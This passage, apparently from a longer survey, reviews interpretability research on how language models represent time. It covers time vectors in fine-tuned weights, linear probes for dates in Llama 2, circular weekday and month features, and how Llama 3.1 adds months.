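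Mixing has since worked in another kind of model. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, used Contriever, a small model that finds documents relevant to a question. They trained versions of it to prefer Wikipedia text as it stood in December 2018 or December 2021, then mixed the two time vectors in proportions based on the questions' date. Their score, out of 100, is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first five results. The questions in this table stated the year.

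| Retriever | Questions about 2019 | Questions about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 version | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| 2021 version | 23.6 | 26.6 |
| Mixture | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| Original Contriever | 29.7 | 31.3 |

The mixture beats both dated versions, but for 2020 it does slightly worse than the original model, which has no time vector. Some of its advantage over the dated versions may therefore come from undoing their specialisation. When the questions do not state the year, the mixture beats the original for both years by about two to three points.

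### Updating a model to a later year

Labelled data usually takes longer to collect than plain text. A company might have a classifier trained on labelled tweets from 2015 and many unlabelled tweets from 2020. Ilharco and colleagues had already addressed a similar problem with an analogy of the form "man is to woman as king is to queen". To classify restaurant reviews without labelled examples, they took the vector from a classifier for Amazon reviews, added a vector from the plain text of restaurant reviews, and subtracted one from the plain text of Amazon reviews. In a medium-sized T5, this raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% for a model fine-tuned on labelled restaurant reviews.

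Nylund and colleagues replaced the two kinds of review with two years. For an early year j and a later year k, they estimated

τ_k ≈ α_1 τ_j + (α_2 τ_k^LM − α_3 τ_j^LM)

The vector τ_j comes from the labelled task in year j, and the two vectors marked LM come from plain text. The difference in brackets represents how the text changed between the years. The formula assumes that if a change in the weights helps the model predict later text, it will also help the model classify that text.

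The method generally helped more as the gap between the years grew, and it worked better in the two larger models. In the smallest model, it did not improve results for political affiliation. The middle-sized model got worse on 2016 and 2017 but improved on 2019 and 2020.

These results depend on heavy tuning. For each target year, the researchers tried 324 combinations (nine values of α_1 and six each of α_2 and α_3) and reported the best. Anyone updating a model in practice would need labelled data from the later year to choose among them, but the method is supposed to make such data unnecessary.

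Multiplying τ_j by a constant, without adding the other two vectors, also improved performance on many tasks, though the full formula usually did better, especially over longer gaps. A rescaled 2015 vector contains no information about 2020, so the gain from rescaling must come from something else. Part of it comes from choosing the best of nine values for α_1. The range includes 1, which leaves the model unchanged, so the best value can never do worse than the starting model. A longer or shorter vector may also correct for too little or too much fine-tuning, whatever the year of the test. Comparing the full formula with the best rescaled vector, instead of the original model, would measure what the plain text contributes.

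Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether past weights can predict future ones when no data from the future is available. Their tasks included predicting news text, sorting academic papers and classifying satellite images. One method continues the latest change in the weights:

θ_future = θ_t + α (θ_t − θ_(t−1))

The best α was sometimes negative, so a step back towards the past would have worked better than a step forward. No method, including several kinds of averaging, consistently beat the latest model. Only shrinking all its weights slightly towards zero consistently avoided making it worse. Here too, rescaling the weights, which uses no information about the future, did at least as well as trying to follow a trend.

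Kim and colleagues report a more favourable result for their retriever. They added half of the 2018 vector and half of the difference between the 2022 and 2021 vectors to the original weights. On questions from December 2023, this model scored 30.0, compared with 27.8 for the 2022 version and 42.5 for one trained on text from 2023. But the comparison leaves out the original Contriever, which scored between 40 and 46 on questions from the same month elsewhere in the paper. The two tests may have used different document collections, but halving the 2018 vector still moves the model back towards the original, which alone might explain the gain.

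### Averaging all the years

Nylund and colleagues also tried to build a single model to cover all years by averaging the year vectors. They compared this with a selective average, which keeps a vector only if it improves performance on validation data, and with ordinary fine-tuning on the text of all years together. The table shows average performance over all years for the smallest T5.

| Model | News perplexity (lower is better) | News summaries, ROUGE-L | Political affiliation, F1 |
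|---|---|---|---|
| Best single year | 34.45 | 38.95 | 0.710 |
| Average of all years | 34.70 | 33.05 | 0.608 |
| Selective average | 34.45 | 38.95 | 0.720 |
| Fine-tuned on all years together | 29.17 | 40.07 | 0.785 |

The plain average is worse than the best single year on all three tasks. The selective average matches the best single year exactly on the two news tasks, so it probably includes only that year's vector.

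The single-step formula does not predict this failure. For one step, averaging five year vectors gives the same result as a step on the combined text of all five years. But fine-tuning on all the text takes five times as many steps, and each one starts from what the model has already learned. Averaging also weakens each vector's contribution. If five vectors have equal length and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, their average extends only 60% as far in each vector's direction as that vector does. Ilharco and colleagues tuned the multiplier when they added vectors, but Nylund and colleagues did not scale the average up, so it may have failed partly because it was too short.

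Direction seems to matter too. Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the months in order. After the first 12 months, the model's overall weight change became less similar to each of the single-year vectors. They conclude that weights that work well across several years lie outside the region between the single-year models.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much the same for nine image tasks in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*. The best weighted sum of the nine task vectors gave a CLIP model an average accuracy of 65.1%. A random search that could also move along one direction outside the space of such sums reached 68.8% with the same additional data.

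The starting point of each fine-tuning run also matters. In *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP models on a sequence of 20 tasks. Merging models that had each started from the original weights worked poorly with each of several merging formulas. Starting each new model from a running average of the earlier ones worked much better and, with enough computation, came close to training on all tasks at once. Separately trained year models resemble the models that started from the original weights, since none of them builds on another's training.

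Combining many vectors can work. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), plain addition worked better as the number of models grew. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the relative gain over the base model rose from 0.06 with two fine-tuned models to 0.36 with twelve. However, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes combinations that fail badly with every merging method. The result for time vectors therefore may not generalize beyond these T5 models and this way of averaging.

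### What the weights encode

The time-vector paper's title suggests more than its experiments support. *How language models perceive time*, a thread on X, interprets the arrangement of the vectors as suggesting "a model of internal time" and speculates about similarities with the human brain. It also misreports the monthly pattern, saying that models do relatively well on other months of the same year, when the paper's stripes show this for the same month in other years. The thread also suggests that the pattern might come from shared month names, which is more plausible given the correct pattern.

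The order of the years appears only when researchers compare several fine-tuned models. They create each year's vector by fine-tuning a separate copy of the pretrained T5, so neither the pretrained model nor the copy fine-tuned on 2015 contains the 2016 vector. Each vector summarises how the text of one period differs from what the pretrained model predicts. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) recovers periods of change from the weights of models fitted to separate time windows. It similarly describes these periods as features of the data in each window, not of a model that learns continuously.

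The information about time is spread across several parts of the network. Nylund and colleagues started with the smallest T5's 2015 weights for political affiliation and replaced some of them with its 2020 weights. On tweets from 2020, the unchanged model had an F1 of 0.590. Replacing only the attention weights raised this to 0.610, and replacing only the feed-forward weights raised it to 0.617. Replacing everything except the embeddings raised it to 0.799, the same as the full 2020 model, so most of the improvement evidently requires changing several parts together.

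These experiments show that a model with the 2015 vector performs better on text from 2015. None of them involved asking a model about a date, so they don't show that it would name 2015 as the current year, or that it uses this direction to answer questions about when something happened.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, come closer to testing this, and they point out that earlier work on updating models, including time vectors, offers little insight into how models represent the current time. They measured a model's "current year" in two ways. They asked for it directly, and they also found the year at which the model switches from past to present or future verbs after prompts such as "In 1960 there". They then fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo2-1B, on instruction data in which they had shifted every year by the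 same amount.

The model's stated year followed the shift almost perfectly, but its verb tenses often did not. After a shift to 1988, the model gave the year as 1988 but still used the past tense for years up to about 2020. After a shift to 2223, it gave the year as 2223, but its verbs changed tense at 2022. The change in tense came within three years of the target year only for shifts to 2017, 2029 and 2041.

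Editing the weights directly separated the two measures even more clearly. One edit moved the model's stated year to 1988 but left the year implied by its verbs at 2023, and another did the reverse. This model's weights therefore have no single setting for the current year that controls all its behaviour. A time vector might change either measure, both or neither, and which of these happened could not be determined from its effect on perplexity.

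*TiMoE* (2025) trains six separate language models on text from consecutive two-year periods between 2013 and 2024 and combines their predictions. For a question about a particular year, it leaves out every model trained on later text. The date therefore determines which weights contribute to the answer, but a rule outside the networks makes the selection.

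## Dates and other quantities in the activations

Time vectors describe changes in a model's weights, not what the model represents about dates as it processes text. After a model processes the name "Cleopatra", its hidden state may already contain some information about when she died. Researchers have used linear probes to look for such information and other experiments to test whether the model uses it.

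### Dates and places in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran six lists of names through Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each name and fitted a linear probe to predict a date, or a latitude and longitude. The table shows R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, for names the probe had not seen. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

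| Names | What the probe predicts | Number of names | Linear probe, 7B | Linear probe, 70B | Nonlinear probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date, 1950–2020 | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | Publication date, 2010–2020 | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |
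| Places in the world | Coordinates | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | Coordinates | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | Coordinates | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

The nonlinear probe, a small neural network that could read a more complicated encoding, did hardly any better than the linear probe. A weighted sum of the hidden state's entries therefore recovers nearly all the information that either probe could find. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the date in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

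### What a successful probe can miss

The probe is trained on the correct dates, so the timeline may come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model stores only which century a person belongs to, with a separate direction for each century and no information about the order of the centuries. A probe could assign the value 1250 to the direction for the 13th century, 1350 to the next, and so on. Its predictions would typically be off by about 25 years, a small error on a scale of 3,000 years, even though the model has no timeline.

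To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole century, decade or year when they fitted the probe, then tested it on the missing block. A probe that had only learned a value for each century would have no value for the missing one. For each name, they measured the share of other names whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so lower is better and guessing gives 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out a block raised this error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. For places in the world, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a whole country was missing. The model therefore seems to represent more than which century a name belongs to, though it could still combine many overlapping periods instead of using one continuous scale.

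The names themselves also contain clues. "Blanche of Castile" sounds medieval even to someone who has never heard of her. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well the spelling alone predicts the answers, using counts of short letter sequences and no language model. For historical figures, spelling gave an R² of 0.60. The probe on the largest model closes a little over half of the gap between this score and a perfect one:

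(0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.58

For headlines, predictions from spelling scored 0.45, and the probe closed 54% of the gap. For songs, films and books, predictions from spelling scored only 0.16, and the probe closed 86% of the gap. For New York City, predictions from spelling scored 0.33, so the largest model's score of 0.36 is not evidence that it has a map of the city. Interpreting a probe score therefore requires knowing how well a simple method can predict from the same text.

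Even when a probe predicts dates clearly better than the spelling does, that doesn't show that any later layer uses the date. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in layer 19 of the smallest Llama 2 had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model prompts ending in "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron's activation at various values. For each of the three works they tried (a song, a film and a book), changing the activation could change the predicted decade.

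The neuron can therefore influence a date, but it may not be specific to dates. When the researchers set it to zero on Wikipedia text, only two of the ten predictions that worsened most were digits of a year. Most of the others were parts of titles, such as "Super" after "the group's seventh studio album,". A neuron that responds to the period of a piece of music could help predict both years and titles.

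Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they looked for a model's representation of the year that determines verb tense. They trained a small subspace of the hidden state so that swapping its contents between two prompts would swap the years. The swaps shifted the tense as intended, but in early layers they also worked more than 90% of the time when the contents came from a four-digit number that was not a date. In those layers, the subspace apparently represents a number that looks like a year, whatever its role in the sentence.

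### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often explain results such as the date probes with the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that each concept has a direction in activation space, and that the distance along it gives the concept's strength. The hidden state is then a sum of these directions, weighted by their strengths.

Park, Choe and Veitch gave a formal version for concepts with two values, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates. If m is such a concept, for example whether the next word is French, then a direction d represents m if moving along it makes m more likely:

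Pr(m = 1 | h + αd) > Pr(m = 1 | h) for α > 0

The move should also leave unrelated concepts unchanged. This definition doesn't cover what lies between the two values. For dates, equal steps along the direction should also correspond to equal numbers of years, or the years should at least fall in order along it.

Comparing directions is also difficult because a model's predictions do not determine the angles between them. For example, the final hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Doubling the first entry of every final hidden state and halving the first entry of every word's output vector leaves the dot products between states and output vectors unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. But the two states become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Park and colleagues therefore proposed a different way of measuring angles, the causal inner product,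 under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

A common defence is that the hypothesis suits the architecture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that networks consist largely of linear operations, which can easily manipulate directions, and that layer normalisation changes a state's length but may preserve its direction. Another defence is that a model can store more concepts than it has directions exactly at right angles. A space with 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 such directions, which seems too few for everything a model knows, but *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of concepts can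 grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each one must be readable with a weighted sum.

The same work distinguishes storing concepts as directions from reading them with weighted sums. Suppose three concepts, A, B and C, are stored as unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only A is present, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the largest correctly identifies A. If A and B are both present, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the reading for A has halved although A has not changed. The representation is still linear, but a linear probe gives the wrong strength. A nonlinear method could recover the right strength by using the fact that each concept is either present or absent.

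### Weekdays on a circle

None of these defences works for a quantity that returns to its starting point, such as the day of the week. Adding a fixed vector v to get from each weekday to the next fails for the same reason it did for antonyms. Seven additions would have to lead back to the start, so 7v = 0 and v must be zero. The rule αq + γ, which can swap antonyms along a single direction, fails too. Seven steps can return every point on a line to its start only if α = 1 and γ = 0, and then the rule doesn't move any point.

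A line can still store seven different values, and a nonlinear layer could treat Sunday as a special case. But the same step then can't work for every day, and Sunday and Monday will be far apart if the other days are in order. A circle solves both problems. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day q at

(cos(2πq/7), sin(2πq/7))

Each day is then about 51.4 degrees from the next. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, or (−0.223, −0.975), and "two days after" means a rotation by 102.9 degrees. The rotation gives

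x′ = (−0.223)(−0.223) − (0.975)(−0.975) = 1
y′ = (0.975)(−0.223) + (−0.223)(−0.975) = 0

The result, (1, 0), is Monday.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped sparse-autoencoder features with similar directions and looked for groups that they could not split into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude can be split because each can vary independently of the other. On a circle, one coordinate restricts the other, so both belong to a single two-dimensional feature. Weekdays and months formed circles in both models, and the years of the 20th century did so in GPT-2.

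The researchers then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly. GPT-2 got only 10 and 8 right, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports a similar gap during the training of OLMo-2-7B, where the geometry of numbers and months appeared long before the model could step through them.

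To test whether Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B used the circle, Engels and colleagues changed the hidden state at the day or month so that its position on the circle matched a different day or month. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, so the model couldn't use another copy of the information. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. Later layers therefore use the circle to identify the day or month in the question, but this doesn't show that they rotate it to find the answer.

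### Adding months in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked "What is six months after August?", it first treats August as 8 and computes 6 + 8 = 14. It later converts 14 into February.

The sum forms at the last token in layer 18. The researchers found no circle for the resulting month at that token until layers 22 to 25. When they transferred the relevant part of the state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they transferred a state from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model answered with the predicted number, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. The model had answered some of the month questions incorrectly, such as the one about twenty months after October. In 63% of transfers from such questions,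 it had still computed the right sum, 30 in this example, so its mistake came after the addition.

The addition does use circles, but they have the periods of ordinary arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10, instead of 12. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 6 is at 216. Adding these gives 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, or 4, the last digit of 14. Circles with other periods supply further information. In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Disabling them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that block lowered it only to 86%.

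These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, whose interventions changed the state at the word for the day or month. The model may store August on a circle of months there and then convert it to a number before adding. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model in detail, and only questions that require adding.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

If position on the circle represents time continuously, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning, perhaps late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved Mistral's state for a weekday slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

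Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time of day. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day along a direction almost at right angles to the circle's plane.

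The points between days on the circle do not seem to represent uncertainty either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, and it moved towards the centre as the prompts became less certain. When Gupta and colleagues moved the state around the circle in layer 2, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

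They also explain why an earlier study found smooth changes. Its researchers moved the state close to the output, where a mixture of two days translates almost directly into a mixture of two answers. Unlike weekdays, temperature and colour have intermediate values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that answers changed smoothly as researchers moved the state along the curves for these concepts. Nearby directions may therefore represent nearby concepts for temperature but not for weekdays.

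### Counting characters

Curved representations also occur for quantities that don't repeat. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. If the lines are 80 characters wide and the current one has 74, an eight-letter word has to go on the next line. The model receives tokens of varying length, so it has to add up their lengths to count the characters in the line.

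The activations for different counts lie along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. On a straight line, counts of 41 and 42 would be hard to tell apart because they would be less than one percent of the range apart. Giving every count its own direction would make them easy to distinguish but would take far more dimensions. The curve is a compromise. Sparse-autoencoder features divide the curve into overlapping sections, with each feature active over a limited range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

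Attention heads then twist the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line's width, which lets the model estimate how much room is left. The model then represents this estimate and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so that a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In open models, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also found features that peak at particular positions instead of rising steadily along the line.

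A linear probe can misrepresent such a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined how models represent the average of a series of random numbers and found that the best probe direction turned as the average changed. The direction that distinguishes 300 from 310 therefore differs from the one that distinguishes 700 from 710, and a single probe for the whole range averages over these directions.

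The scale can also change between layers. *The Other Mind* (2025) found that models first represent years by the logarithm of the number, and in deeper layers increasingly by the distance from a reference year. For historical periods, *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous path that can be used to shift a model's style and vocabulary towards a chosen era. The paths for Chinese and English had similar shapes. However, these results concern how a model writes, and a model could imitate the prose of 1800 without using the same path to work out when something happened.

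### Comparing two numbers

A curved representation doesn't mean that a model uses the curvature. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with text like "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The hidden states for the numbers lay on a curve, but moving a state along one direction was enough to change which number the model chose.

An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number, y_1, to the position of the second, y_2. The state there then contains

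x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)

where v_1 and v_2 are nearly perpendicular directions, and f_1 and f_2 convert each number into a distance. If both functions left the numbers unchanged, subtracting one distance from the other would give 60 − 10 = 50, and the positive sign would show that the first number is larger. Qwen takes a less direct route. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of the numbers or compare them within a limited range. Six more in layer 15 combine the results into one comparison for the whole range.

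When the researchers copied the state for the pair 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, so the state had conveyed that the first number was larger, not that it was 60. Hindupur and colleagues used training to find some of the directions. Like the search that Makelov and colleagues criticised, this risks finding directions that change the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. The copying head and the twelve neurons make this less likely, because they show how the information reaches the answer. The experiments show that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but the model may also have other ways to compare numbers.

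### What remains of "a concept is a direction"

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that the strongest version of the linear hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction that works everywhere, is "almost certainly false". The same work still considers directions a useful approximation for some concepts over a limited range. A version that fits quantities better is

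h ≈ h_0 + V g(q)

where h_0 is the rest of the hidden state, q is the quantity, g(q) is a point on a curve with a few coordinates, and the columns of V are the directions for those coordinates. If g(q) is just q, this is the original hypothesis. For weekdays, g(q) is a point on a circle. Engels and colleagues still call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a small flat subspace, which the model adds to the rest of the state.

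For numbers, earlier work found a helix, which combines a circle with a straight axis, as in

g(n) = (n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

The numbers 30 and 40 have the same position on this circle but differ along the axis. The axis is enough to decide which is larger, while the circle gives the last digit of a sum. A probe that finds only the axis would identify a real direction but miss information required for addition. A claim that a direction represents a quantity therefore has to specify the layer, range and operation it applies to.

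These results fit the idea that models look up procedures better than the idea that they look up answers. The numbers from 1 to 100 form 10,000 ordered pairs to add, and 28 neurons that also handle months and hours can't hold a separate entry for each pair. The weights store a method, and the question about August leads the model to use it, much as a query would retrieve a program from Chollet's database. The method then calculates a result that need not have been stored.

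Look-up may also occur before or after the calculation. A model that has read "Cleopatra" can't calculate when she died from the letters of her name, so it has to retrieve the date or something that implies it. The model could convert 14 into February by another retrieval, from a small table of months, or by subtracting 12. Feucht and colleagues did not examine that step.
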